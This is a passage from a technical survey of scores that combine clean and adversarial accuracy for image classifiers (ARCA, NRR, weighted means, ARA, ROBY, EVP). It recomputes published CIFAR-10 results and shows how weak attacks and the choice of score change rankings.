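$$\mathrm{ARC}(f_1, f_2) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[d_2(x, x')\big], \qquad x' = \arg\min_{t}\, d_2(x,t) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; f_1(t) \ne f_1(x),\; d_2(x,t) < \delta_2$$

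If no input within δ₂ changes the label, the distance counts as δ₂. ARC is an average distance to the nearest label change, like the one Fawzi and colleagues used in 2015, but capped at δ₂ because the oracle, a person, is assumed to change the label beyond that distance too. Suppose δ₂ is 11 and a classifier's predictions on three images change at distances of 2, 5 and 30. The last distance counts as 11, so ARC is (2 + 5 + 11)/3 = 6.

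Wang and colleagues prove that ARC/δ₂ equals 1 exactly when the classifier is strong-robust in the strictest sense. ARC averages distances that are capped at δ₂, so it reaches δ₂ only if almost every input has the maximum distance, meaning that no perturbation within δ₂ changes the input's label. Conversely, if no such perturbation exists, every distance counts as δ₂, so the average is also δ₂.

A constant classifier also has the maximum ARC, so Wang and colleagues multiply by accuracy to get ARCA, or ARC with accuracy:

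$$\mathrm{ARCA}(f_1) = \mathrm{Accuracy}(f_1) \times \frac{\mathrm{ARC}(f_1, f_2)}{\delta_2}$$

Nobody can write down a person's d₂ for photographs, so the paper substitutes the ℓ∞ distance, counted in the 255 brightness steps of a pixel value. It also assumes that any change of δ₂ or more alters the oracle's label. This isn't literally true, because slightly brightening a whole photograph of a dog leaves it a photograph of a dog. Even the tested network's accuracy fell only from 93.95% to 93.77% when every pixel value was moved up or down at random by ten steps, which is nearly δ₂.

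An attack can find smaller changes that alter the oracle's label. Bartoldson and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of eight steps. On the images their best network got wrong under attack, people's average performance was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. The distance at which a person changes the label therefore depends on the image and the direction of the change. With a single δ₂, the oracle has little influence on the calculation, and δ₂ acts as an ordinary perturbation budget.

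### Recomputing the published scores

Wang and colleagues compared three versions of a VGG network, a common convolutional design, on CIFAR-10, including one with no defence and one that used stability training. This earlier method adds random noise to each image and penalises differences between the network's class probabilities for the clean and noisy images.

The remaining version used Siamese training, which the paper proposed. This method passes an image and a randomly perturbed copy through two copies of the network that share the same weights. The training loss penalises the Euclidean distance between the two networks' outputs at the layer before the final classification. This is meant to place inputs that look alike to the oracle close together in the network's feature space. Neither method uses an attack during training.

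They attacked each network with the one-step method FGSM at strengths of one to ten brightness steps:

| Attack strength | No defence | Siamese training | Stability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.95% | 93.96% | 93.81% |
| 1 | 78.07% | 93.88% | 78.01% |
| 2 | 61.38% | 90.13% | 60.34% |
| 3 | 50.07% | 86.73% | 49.21% |
| 4 | 42.86% | 83.85% | 41.51% |
| 5 | 37.67% | 81.21% | 36.33% |
| 6 | 33.60% | 78.61% | 32.08% |
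| 7 | 29.70% | 76.09% | 28.09% |
| 8 | 26.23% | 73.21% | 25.11% |
| 9 | 23.53% | 69.67% | 22.43% |
| 10 | 20.92% | 65.98% | 20.25% |
| **ARC** | 4.9798 | 8.9332 | 4.8717 |
| **ARCA** | 0.4253 | 0.7631 | 0.4155 |

To get from these accuracies to ARC, it helps to rewrite the average distance as a sum. When distances are whole numbers of steps,

$$\mathrm{ARC} = \sum_{j=0}^{\delta_2 - 1} \big(\text{share of predictions that no perturbation of up to } j \text{ steps changes}\big)$$

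In the example with three images, all three predictions survive strengths 0 and 1, two survive strengths 2 to 4, and one survives strengths 5 to 10. The sum is 2 × 1 + 3 × ⅔ + 6 × ⅓ = 6, the same as before.

The published ARC values are exactly the sums of the accuracies in each column. For the undefended network:

$$0.9395 + 0.7807 + 0.6138 + \dots + 0.2092 = 4.9798, \qquad \mathrm{ARCA} = 0.9395 \times \frac{4.9798}{11} = 0.4253$$

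The other two columns work the same way. The paper gives its threshold, δ₂, as 10, but only a value of 11 reproduces the published ARCA values. Adding up accuracies over a range of perturbation strengths is also one way to measure the area under the accuracy–perturbation curve.

The same calculation reproduces the MNIST scores, which range only from 0.953 for the undefended network to 0.958 with Siamese training and 0.965 with adversarial training. (The CIFAR-10 comparison has no adversarially trained network because Wang and colleagues believed that earlier versions of the method could not be used with batch normalisation, which is standard in such networks.) The undefended MNIST network scores so well because a change of ten brightness steps is a weak attack on black-and-white digits. When Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3, or about 76 steps, FGSM cut the accuracy of their naturally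 trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

### Counting accuracy twice

The definition of ARC counts stable predictions, whether or not they are correct. The estimate uses accuracy under attack instead, which counts only correct predictions. For instance, every prediction is stable at strength 0, so that term of the sum is 1 in the definition but equals the clean accuracy in the estimate.

The estimated ARC therefore already contains clean accuracy, and ARCA multiplies by it again. Wang and colleagues don't mention this, but a short calculation from their figures shows the effect. Let A be the clean accuracy and s the fraction of it that the network keeps on average over strengths 0 to 10. The estimated ARC/δ₂ is then A × s, so

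$$\mathrm{ARCA} = A \times (A \times s) = A^2 s$$

The undefended network has a clean accuracy of 93.95% and an average accuracy of 45.27%, so s, the ratio of average to clean accuracy, is 0.4819. Multiplying the square of clean accuracy by s gives the same ARCA as before, 0.4253. Because clean accuracy is squared, raising it by 1% of its value while s stays the same raises ARCA by about 2%.

Multiplying by clean accuracy can change which classifier ranks higher. Suppose one classifier has 95% clean accuracy and an average of 50% over the eleven strengths, and another has 80% and 58%. The second has the higher estimated ARC, but the first has the higher ARCA, 0.475 against 0.464.

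The definition and the estimate differ most for classifiers that are stable but often wrong. The extreme case is the constant classifier, which has 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the definition, its ARC/δ₂ is 1 and its ARCA is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. Under the estimate, its accuracy is 10% at all eleven strengths, so its ARC is 1.1 and its ARCA is 0.10 × 1.1/11 = 0.01. The theorem about strong-robustness doesn't hold for the estimate, because an estimated ARC/δ₂ of 1 also requires perfect accuracy.

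The difference is smaller for accurate networks. If the FGSM results were exact, the definition would give the undefended VGG network an ARCA between 0.43 and 0.48, depending on how many of its wrong predictions are stable. The definition includes the extra factor of accuracy because stability alone would give a constant classifier the top score. The estimate averages accuracies under attack, which already gives that classifier only 0.10, so the extra factor is unnecessary there.

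### The effect of weak attacks

ARC depends on the *nearest* perturbation that changes a label, but FGSM tries only one perturbation per image at each strength. The ten perturbed versions of an image lie along a single line from the original, apart from any clipping to the valid pixel range, and most harmful perturbations lie off that line. If FGSM misses the nearest one, it overestimates the distance, which makes both ARC and ARCA too high.

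The Siamese result looks far too good. The network kept 73.21% accuracy at strength 8, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and its clean accuracy was 93.96%. In 2024, the largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained was only half a point more robust, though it was tested with the much stronger AutoAttack. A small network trained with random noise is unlikely to have nearly matched it eight years earlier with no loss of clean accuracy.

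A later test of stability training supports this suspicion. The method kept 25.11% accuracy in the FGSM test at strength 8. Zhang and colleagues re-implemented it and measured 94.64% clean accuracy, but only 0.15% under 20 steps of PGD at almost the same budget. They used a different network, a WideResNet-34-10, so the change of attack may not explain the whole difference. However, the 25.11% was not evidence of a working defence, since the undefended VGG network kept 26.23% in the same FGSM test.

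Mądry and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they attacked the same CIFAR-10 networks with both methods at a budget of eight steps. The last two columns multiply their accuracies into a simple combined score:

| Training of the wide network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 20-step PGD | Clean × FGSM | Clean × PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.311 | 0.033 |
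| Against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.859 | 0 |
| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.490 | 0.400 |

The network trained against FGSM ranks first by a wide margin when the attack is FGSM, but last when the attack is PGD, below the network with no defence. Its accuracy under FGSM is higher than its clean accuracy. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the FGSM attack must be failing. The ranking reverses in the same way for the smaller network in the same experiments.

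A weak attack can change the ranking of classifiers because it raises the scores of the least robust ones most. Replacing PGD with FGSM adds 10.3 points to the robust accuracy of the PGD-trained network, 29.2 points to that of the naturally trained one and 95.1 points to that of the FGSM-trained one. For the TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues, which held up fairly well under later attacks, the difference is only 4.45 points (61.06% under FGSM against 56.61% under PGD).

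PGD can cause the same problem if its settings are too weak. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested logit squeezing, which trains a network on noisy images and penalises large class scores. Like Siamese training, it uses random noise instead of an attack. They compared it with adversarial training on batches that were half clean and half attacked, using CIFAR-10 and a budget of 16 steps:

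| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps | PGD, 400 steps, 100 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Half adversarial training | 73.8% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |

Under ten-step PGD, logit squeezing has higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training, so any sensible combined score would rank it higher. Under the strongest attack, the product of the two accuracies is 0.014 for logit squeezing and 0.054 for adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues found that logit squeezing creates many small peaks in the loss surface, where a gradient-based attack gets stuck. Larger steps and many random starting points help the attack escape them. On MNIST, larger steps and 10,000 starting points cut robust accuracy from 70.6% to 5.0% for logit squeezing, but only from 95.6% to 88.2% for adversarial training.

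A standard attack can also overstate the robustness of defences that choose among several networks at random. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports that one such ensemble had 61.1% robust accuracy under an improved version of PGD, about 15 points more than a single adversarially trained network. An attack designed for ensembles cut the figure to 40.7%, about five points below the single network. This attack is also called ARC but is unrelated to the measure.

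These errors also affect any score that rises with measured robust accuracy. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the score is an upper bound too, and a higher upper bound doesn't prove a higher true score. If a perfect attack succeeded on every image from strength 1 upwards, only the Siamese network's clean accuracy would remain in the sum, and its ARCA would be 0.9396²/11, or about 0.08. The published tests therefore show only that its ARCA under a perfect attack lies between 0.08 and 0.763. The undefended network's range, 0.08 to 0.425, overlaps with this, so the tests don't prove that Siamese training made the network more robust.

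If one classifier's certified lower bound is higher than another's score under attack, the first ranks higher. Mosbach and colleagues note that these bounds are usually too small to be useful unless the network is trained to increase them. Most comparisons of combined scores therefore depend on how thorough the attacks on each classifier were.

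## What changes when the two accuracies are averaged?

Recent papers on adversarial training that combine clean and robust accuracy usually average them instead of multiplying them. An average requires only the two accuracies, which most papers already report, and no oracle or distance threshold. But different kinds of average can rank the same two classifiers differently.

### The formulas and their origins

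Let a be a classifier's clean accuracy and r its robust accuracy, both in per cent. The simplest score is a weighted arithmetic mean, with a weight w between 0 and 1 on robust accuracy:

$$\text{Weighted Robust Accuracy} = (1-w)\,a + w\,r$$

Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, use this score with w = 0.5 and credit it to earlier work. Their method, B-MTARD, trains a small network to imitate two others, one accurate on clean images and one robust.

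Robust error is natural error plus boundary error, which is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong only under attack. If the score is a weighted mean with weight w on robust accuracy, then 100% minus the score equals the natural error plus w times the boundary error. With equal weights, an image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack lowers the score twice as much as one that it gets wrong only under attack. Zhang and colleagues suggested weighting the two errors when they introduced this split.

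Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, use the harmonic mean instead and call it the Natural-Robustness Ratio, or NRR:

$$\mathrm{NRR} = \frac{2ar}{a+r}$$

Despite its name, NRR is not a ratio of the two accuracies. Gowda and colleagues present it as a new metric, but a more general version had appeared five years earlier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning*, studied classifiers that see only a few labelled images of each new class. They wanted a single number for comparing defences, and borrowed the F-beta score that researchers in information retrieval use to combine precision and recall:

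$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{a\,r}{\beta^2 a + r}$$

Setting β = 1 gives NRR. A larger β puts more weight on robust accuracy. Li and colleagues recommend β = 2 for users who care mainly about robustness and β = 0.5 for those who want to preserve clean accuracy. They used 0.5 themselves, reasoning that clean inputs are more common in practice.

The remaining score is the ratio r/a, the share of a classifier's correct answers that stay correct under attack. *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls it normalised adversarial accuracy. The paper tests binarised networks, which save memory and computation by restricting weights and internal signals to +1 and −1. These networks differ in clean accuracy, and dividing by it is meant to make their robustness comparable. The paper's overall "robustness score" averages the ratio over several attacks. Against five attacks that used full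 knowledge of the network, the score was 32.16% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and between 6.08% and 20.77% for the seven binarised ones.

Recent papers use several of these scores. Wang and Liu reported both the equal-weight mean and NRR for their RPAT method in 2025, and Wang and colleagues did the same for *Robust Alignment* in 2026. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) divides all its robustness results by clean accuracy, but also reports clean accuracy separately.

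### Undefended and constant classifiers

Two extreme classifiers expose the differences between the scores. One is a network from Zhao and colleagues' B-MTARD experiments that had natural training and no defence. The other labels every image "cat". The last row adds the same network architecture trained with B-MTARD, for comparison. All the figures are for CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

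| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Equal-weight mean | NRR | Ratio r/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 93.35% | 0% | 46.68 | 0 | 0% |
| Always "cat" | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| B-MTARD | 89.09% | 44.58% | 66.84 | 59.42 | 50.04% |

The equal-weight mean gives the undefended network nearly 47 points for clean accuracy alone. On harder datasets, clean accuracy can be enough to give an undefended network a higher mean than one with a real defence. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same architecture on Tiny ImageNet, the undefended network had 62.09% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, for a mean of 31.05. The TRADES network had 43.81% and 12.82%, for a mean of 28.32. NRR reverses this order, with 0 for the undefended network and 19.84 for TRADES.

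NRR has the opposite weakness, because clean accuracy has almost no effect on it when robust accuracy r is very small. NRR is then close to 2r, and when r is zero, NRR is zero whether clean accuracy is 50% or 99%. NRR therefore doesn't help a user choose among undefended networks.

The ratio gives the constant classifier a perfect score because an attack can't change its answers. This makes the ratio unsuitable for ranking classifiers by itself. It is still useful alongside clean accuracy because it separates how often a classifier is right from how easily an attack overturns its correct answers. Multiplying the ratio by clean accuracy gives r.

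In the striped-interval example of Zhang and colleagues, one classifier has perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, while another ignores its input and always predicts the same class. Both have an equal-weight mean of 50, so that score cannot separate them. NRR and the ratio are higher for the constant classifier, but any weighted mean with more than half its weight on clean accuracy is higher for the fragile one.

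### Exchange rates

Most real comparisons are less extreme. One classifier is a few points better on clean images and the other a few points better under attack. The winner then depends on the score's exchange rate, the number of points of clean accuracy that one more point of robust accuracy can replace without changing the score. For a score S, the rate is

$$\frac{\partial S/\partial r}{\partial S/\partial a}$$

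For the product ar, the derivative with respect to r is a and the derivative with respect to a is r, so the rate is a/r. For NRR, the reciprocal is easier to work with, since 2/NRR = 1/a + 1/r. The derivatives of this sum with respect to r and a are -1/r² and -1/a², and dividing the first by the second gives a rate of (a/r)². The same steps for F-beta give β²(a/r)².

The last column below applies these formulas to a classifier with 85% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, which is typical of a moderately sized CIFAR-10 network:

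| Score | Exchange rate | At a = 85, r = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with 80% weight on clean accuracy | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| F-beta, β = 0.5 | 0.25(a/r)² | 0.72 |
| Equal-weight mean | 1 | 1 |
| Product | a/r | 1.7 |
| NRR | (a/r)² | 2.89 |
| F-beta, β = 2 | 4(a/r)² | 11.56 |

The exchange rates hold for small changes. The ratio r/a has no such rate, because it rises when clean accuracy falls and robust accuracy stays the same.

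Swapping a and r changes neither NRR nor the equal-weight mean, but NRR is usually more sensitive to robust accuracy. It is a harmonic mean, which responds more to the smaller number, and robust accuracy is nearly always well below clean accuracy. At these values, an extra point of robust accuracy raises NRR almost three times as much as an extra point of clean accuracy.

The same effect changes the meaning of the weights in F-beta. With β = 0.5, Li and colleagues describe clean accuracy as having a weight of 4/5 and robust accuracy 1/5. These are weights in a harmonic mean, so the exchange rate also depends on the two accuracies. Once robust accuracy drops below half of clean accuracy, the rate passes 1, and an extra point of robust accuracy raises the score more than an extra point of clean accuracy does. In their test of the strongest PGD attack on miniImageNet, a few-shot dataset, their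 method had 67.67% clean accuracy and 32.44% robust accuracy, for an exchange rate of 1.09.

Replacing F-beta with an arithmetic mean that uses the same weights reverses the order of two of the other defences in that test. The first had 66.27% clean and 32.24% robust accuracy, and the second had 68.39% and 27.09%. The first scores higher under F-beta, 54.71 to 52.40, but the second scores higher under the arithmetic mean, 60.13 to 59.46.

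Published comparisons between the equal-weight mean and NRR show similar reversals. In each row below, the classifier on the left has higher clean accuracy and the one on the right has higher robust accuracy. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| More accurate (clean / robust) | More robust (clean / robust) | Clean points lost per robust point gained | Equal-weight means | NRRs |
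|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-MTARD (88.20% / 47.44%) | RSLAD (83.99% / 50.98%) | 1.19 | 67.82, 67.49 | 61.70, 63.45 |
| KD+SWA (84.06% / 49.82%) | RPAT++ (82.63% / 51.00%) | 1.21 | 66.94, 66.82 | 62.56, 63.07 |
| CURE (87.05% / 52.10%) | LAS-AT (85.24% / 53.58%) | 1.22 | 69.58, 69.41 | 65.19, 65.79 |

The rows come from Zhao and colleagues, Wang and Liu, and Gowda and colleagues respectively. RSLAD trains a network to imitate a single robust network. KD+SWA smooths a network's outputs and weights during adversarial training. RPAT++ adds the RPAT term to a strong earlier method. CURE, from Gowda and colleagues, starts from a naturally trained network and updates only the weights with the strongest training signals. LAS-AT uses a second network to choose the attacks for training.

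Moving from left to right loses about 1.2 clean points for each robust point gained. The equal-weight mean breaks even at a loss of 1 clean point per robust point, and NRR at a loss of between 2.6 and 3.1 for these pairs, so the mean always ranks the more accurate classifier higher and NRR the more robust one. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the two scores give robustness different weights relative to clean accuracy.

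The same calculation shows that whether MixedNUTS beats its robust component on CIFAR-10 depends on the rate at which we trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. The mixture gained about 1.4 clean points for each robust point it lost. Its equal-weight mean rose from 82.17 to 82.45, but its NRR fell from 80.67 to 80.48. On CIFAR-100, where the mixture gained far more clean accuracy than it lost in robust accuracy, both scores rose.

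### Ranking one sweep by every score

The TRADES experiments of Zhang and colleagues allow a cleaner test because only the emphasis on stability, 1/λ, changes. Applying each score to the ten CIFAR-10 networks gives these values, with each column's highest in bold:

| 1/λ | Mean, 80% clean | Equal-weight mean | F-beta, β = 0.5 | Product ÷ 100 | NRR | F-beta, β = 2 | Ratio r/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
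| 0.1 | 78.35 | 58.92 | 61.35 | 24.22 | 41.11 | 30.92 | 29.05% |
| 0.2 | **79.19** | 63.64 | 70.24 | 33.77 | 53.07 | 42.65 | 42.11% |
| 0.4 | 78.63 | 64.71 | 71.84 | 36.48 | 56.38 | 46.40 | 47.21% |
| 0.6 | 78.67 | 65.44 | 72.70 | 37.95 | 57.99 | 48.24 | 49.57% |
| 0.8 | 78.52 | 65.64 | 72.93 | 38.48 | 58.62 | 49.00 | 50.71% |
| 1.0 | 78.54 | 65.85 | 73.15 | 38.88 | 59.04 | 49.50 | 51.35% |
| 2.0 | 77.82 | 66.72 | **73.88** | 41.09 | 61.59 | 52.81 | 56.58% |
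| 3.0 | 76.99 | **66.75** | 73.69 | 41.63 | 62.38 | 54.08 | 59.26% |
| 4.0 | 76.37 | 66.58 | 73.37 | **41.66** | **62.57** | 54.55 | 60.62% |
| 5.0 | 75.50 | 66.18 | 72.79 | 41.38 | 62.53 | **54.81** | **61.97%** |

The network that scores best therefore has a 1/λ of 0.2, 2, 3, 4 or 5, depending on which score is used. The networks at 0.2 and 5 differ by about 8 points of clean accuracy and 13 points of robust accuracy, so the choice of score matters a lot in practice.

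Where each score peaks depends on its exchange rate, the number of clean points that offset one robust point. Going from 2 to 3 loses 0.97 clean points per robust point gained, just under the equal-weight mean's rate of 1, so the mean rises slightly. Going from 3 to 4 loses 1.59, so the mean falls, but NRR keeps rising because its rate is about 2.8. Going from 4 to 5 loses 3.03, so NRR falls, but F-beta with β = 2 still rises because its rate is more than 10. The mean with 80% weight on clean accuracy has a rate of only 0.25, so it rises on the first step, which loses 0.16, and falls on the next, which loses 0.44.

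F-beta with β = 2 and the ratio are both highest at the end of the sweep, so a network with an even higher 1/λ might score better on either. The constant classifier that TRADES approaches as 1/λ grows would have the highest ratio.

Many of the differences between neighbouring settings are too small to matter. The equal-weight mean is only 0.03 points higher at 3 than at 2. Zhang and colleagues report an uncertainty at 3 of 0.41 points in clean accuracy and 0.32 in robust accuracy. If these are independent standard deviations, the uncertainty in the mean is about 0.26 points, roughly ten times the difference. NRR differs by 0.04 points between 4 and 5, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.3. Settings from 2 to 4 can therefore be treated as tied on the equal-weight mean, and those from 3 to 5 as tied on NRR. The mean that favours clean accuracy has a clearer peak at 0.2, about half a point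 above the next-best setting, with a combined uncertainty of about a quarter of a point.

The same caution applies to comparisons between methods. Wang and colleagues report three-run averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *Robust Alignment* training reached 83.69% clean and 47.94% robust accuracy, and Consistency-AT, the best of the four standard methods, reached 83.42% and 47.72%. The equal-weight means differ by 0.25 points. The individual accuracies have reported spreads of 0.21 to 0.27 points, which imply an uncertainty of about 0.24 in that difference, again assuming the errors are independent. Both this paper and Wang and Liu print a mean or an NRR to three decimal places in their comparisons, which suggests far more precision than three runs can provide.

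On MNIST, the choice of score matters much less. At 1/λ = 3, a/r is 1.04, so the exchange rates of the equal-weight mean, the product and NRR are all between 1 and 1.08. The equal-weight mean is 97.405 at 1/λ = 3, 4 and 5. Scores that weight the two accuracies symmetrically disagree mainly when robust accuracy is far below clean accuracy, as it still is on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Does a high NRR show balance?

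Gowda and colleagues say that a high NRR indicates a well-balanced trade-off, and that a low one suggests the network may favour one accuracy over the other. Wang and Liu repeat this interpretation. There is some truth in it, which becomes visible when NRR is written as the equal-weight mean minus a penalty:

$$\mathrm{NRR} = \frac{a+r}{2} - \frac{(a-r)^2}{2(a+r)}$$

Among classifiers with the same mean, the one with the smallest gap between its two accuracies has the highest NRR. But classifiers rarely have the same mean, and a higher mean can make up for a larger gap. In the AutoAttack results of Gowda and colleagues for a WideResNet-34-10, CURE and TRADES have almost the same NRR:

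| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap | Equal-weight mean | Penalty | NRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 87.05% | 52.10% | 34.95 | 69.58 | 4.39 | 65.19 |
| TRADES | 84.73% | 52.95% | 31.78 | 68.84 | 3.67 | 65.17 |

CURE's clean accuracy is 2.32 points higher and its robust accuracy is 0.85 points lower. The gap between the two accuracies is therefore over three points wider, yet its NRR is very slightly higher. Classifiers that differ much more can also have the same NRR. A classifier with 65% clean and 65% robust accuracy has an NRR of 65, and so does one with 95% clean and 49.4% robust accuracy.

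NRR can rank the less balanced of two classifiers higher. In Wang and Liu's tests of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training gave 82.92% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy, while MART gave 77.93% and 46.70%. Robust accuracy is practically the same, so the gap between clean and robust accuracy is about five points wider for ordinary adversarial training. Its NRR is still higher, 59.78 against 58.40, because it classifies more clean images correctly, which is a good reason to prefer it but doesn't make it more balanced.

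The idea of balance also fits these two accuracies poorly. Robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy, whereas precision can be higher or lower than recall. A network that has lost a lot of clean accuracy in exchange for stability tends to have a small gap between the two, and the constant classifier has none. The penalty in NRR can therefore detect a network with too little robustness, but not one that has lost too much clean accuracy. A low NRR may also just mean that the task is hard. CURE's NRR on a ResNet-18 falls from 65.04 on CIFAR-10 to 38.27 on CIFAR-100, where both of its accuracies are much lower.

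A high NRR guarantees a minimum robust accuracy. Since clean accuracy can't exceed 100%, a classifier with an NRR of 65 must have a robust accuracy of at least 48.1%, while an equal-weight mean of 65 guarantees only 30%. In either case, clean accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 100%.

The guarantee also depends on the attack. In their main comparison, Gowda and colleagues calculated NRR using the C&W attack, a single optimisation-based method, and CURE ranked first on the WideResNet with 67.60. When they recalculated NRR with AutoAttack, CURE scored 65.19, behind two other methods.

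## How can one score cover attacks of many strengths?

NRR and the equal-weight mean both use robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget, but a network that ranks first at 8/255 may rank lower at 2/255. Several other scores summarise the whole accuracy–perturbation curve, which shows how accuracy falls from its clean value as the budget grows.

### Curves that cross

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each resulting network at every budget with 20 steps of PGD. Three of the networks had these accuracies:

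| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

A test at 8/255 ranks the three networks in the opposite order from a test at 1/255. If accuracy falls in a straight line between the tested budgets, the networks trained at 1/255 and 8/255 are equally accurate at about 2.1/255. Someone who expects only perturbations of 1/255 but relies on the standard test would choose a network whose robust accuracy at that budget is 6.5 points lower and whose clean accuracy is 9 points lower.

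Crossings like this are common. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) compared four robust training methods on small CIFAR-10 networks. Adversarial training had the lowest robust error of the four at a budget of 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). They also prove that for any two lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every budget on the first list and the other has the lower robust error at every budget on the second. Robust error never falls as the budget grows, but it can rise in steps, so two error curves can cross any number of times.

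Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as the budget changed. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported curves for its 16 defences because accuracy at a few chosen budgets may not fully reflect a classifier's behaviour. The practice spread slowly, and 12 of the 22 robustness papers that Risse and colleagues found at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

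Plotting accuracy against perturbation budget with PGD takes a separate attack for each budget. Other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel each image, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that a single run of such an attack gives the whole curve. Accuracy at any budget is the share of images for which that perturbation is larger than the budget.

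### Area above chance

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, proposed the accuracy-robustness area, or ARA. If a(ε) is accuracy under attack at budget ε, and N is the accuracy of a naive classifier that ignores its input, then

$$\mathrm{ARA} = \int_0^{S} \big(a(\varepsilon) - N\big)\,d\varepsilon$$

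Here S is the budget at which the classifier's accuracy falls to N. When the curve is close to a straight line, the region under it and above N is roughly a triangle, so ARA is about ½S(a(0) − N).

Woods and colleagues measure budgets as a root-mean-square change per input value, which is the ℓ2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is about 0.009 on this scale. They compared their own ResNet-44 with a ResNet-50 from Mądry's group:

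| Network | Clean accuracy | S | ½S(a(0) − N) | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from Mądry's group | 90.9% | about 0.03 | 0.0121 | 0.0124 |
| ResNet-44 of Woods and colleagues | 68.4% | about 0.07 | 0.0204 | 0.0197 |

The curves cross at about 0.013, so the ResNet-50 is still more accurate at the usual budget. But the ResNet-44 has an almost 60% higher ARA because it keeps some accuracy against much stronger attacks.

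If N were not subtracted, the area would equal the average distance to the nearest misclassification. (Average certified radius is a similar score based on distances that researchers can prove are safe.) A constant classifier's accuracy never falls, so the area under its curve is infinite, but subtracting N makes its ARA zero.

To estimate ARA, Woods and colleagues ran a 450-step minimum-distance attack on 1,000 correctly classified images and added a distance of zero for each misclassified image they came across while collecting that sample. The user chooses the norm, the attack and the naive baseline, but no maximum budget. Without a maximum, ARA can reward a network for ignoring a real change of class. The ResNet-44 reaches chance accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9, nearly eight times the usual budget, and a change that large may alter what a photograph shows.

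### Counting only usable accuracy

A network with 30% accuracy under attack is well above chance on CIFAR-10, but few people would use it. ROBY, a software tool that Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues (2021), in *ROBY*, introduced, therefore measures how much of a range of alterations a classifier can take before its accuracy becomes unacceptable. The user sets a minimum accuracy Θ and a range of alteration levels from L to U, and the score is the share of that range in which accuracy is at least Θ:

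$$\mathrm{ROBY} = \frac{1}{U-L}\int_L^U H\big(a(l) - \Theta\big)\,dl, \qquad H(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & x \ge 0 \\ 0 & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

ROBY is meant for natural alterations such as blur, compression or a change of brightness. Accuracy can fall and then recover as these alterations get stronger, so testing only a few levels of strength can give a badly wrong score. *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues) gives an example in which ten evenly spaced levels produce a score of 100% when the true value is about 50%. Testing many levels is slow, since 1,000 levels on 1,000 images take about 28 hours if each alteration takes a tenth of a second.

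They solve this by testing more levels only where the curve might cross Θ. For compression of MNIST digits, this took 17 levels and 39 minutes and gave a score of 4.49%. The full calculation took 1,024 levels and 2,365 minutes and gave 4.59%. The problem is easier for adversarial attacks, because true robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows. The score is then the budget at which accuracy falls below Θ, divided by the maximum budget. Repeatedly halving the search range can locate that budget to within a thousandth of the full range in about ten tests.

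ROBY ignores how far accuracy is above Θ. If Θ is 80%, a classifier that stays at 95% over the whole range scores the same as one that stays at 81%. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, keep the threshold, which they call τ, but add up the accuracy above it as well. Their score, EVP, is the area under the curve up to the budget D at which accuracy drops below τ:

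$$\mathrm{EVP}(\tau) = \int_0^{D_\tau} a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon, \qquad D_\tau = \inf\{\varepsilon : a(\varepsilon) < \tau\}$$

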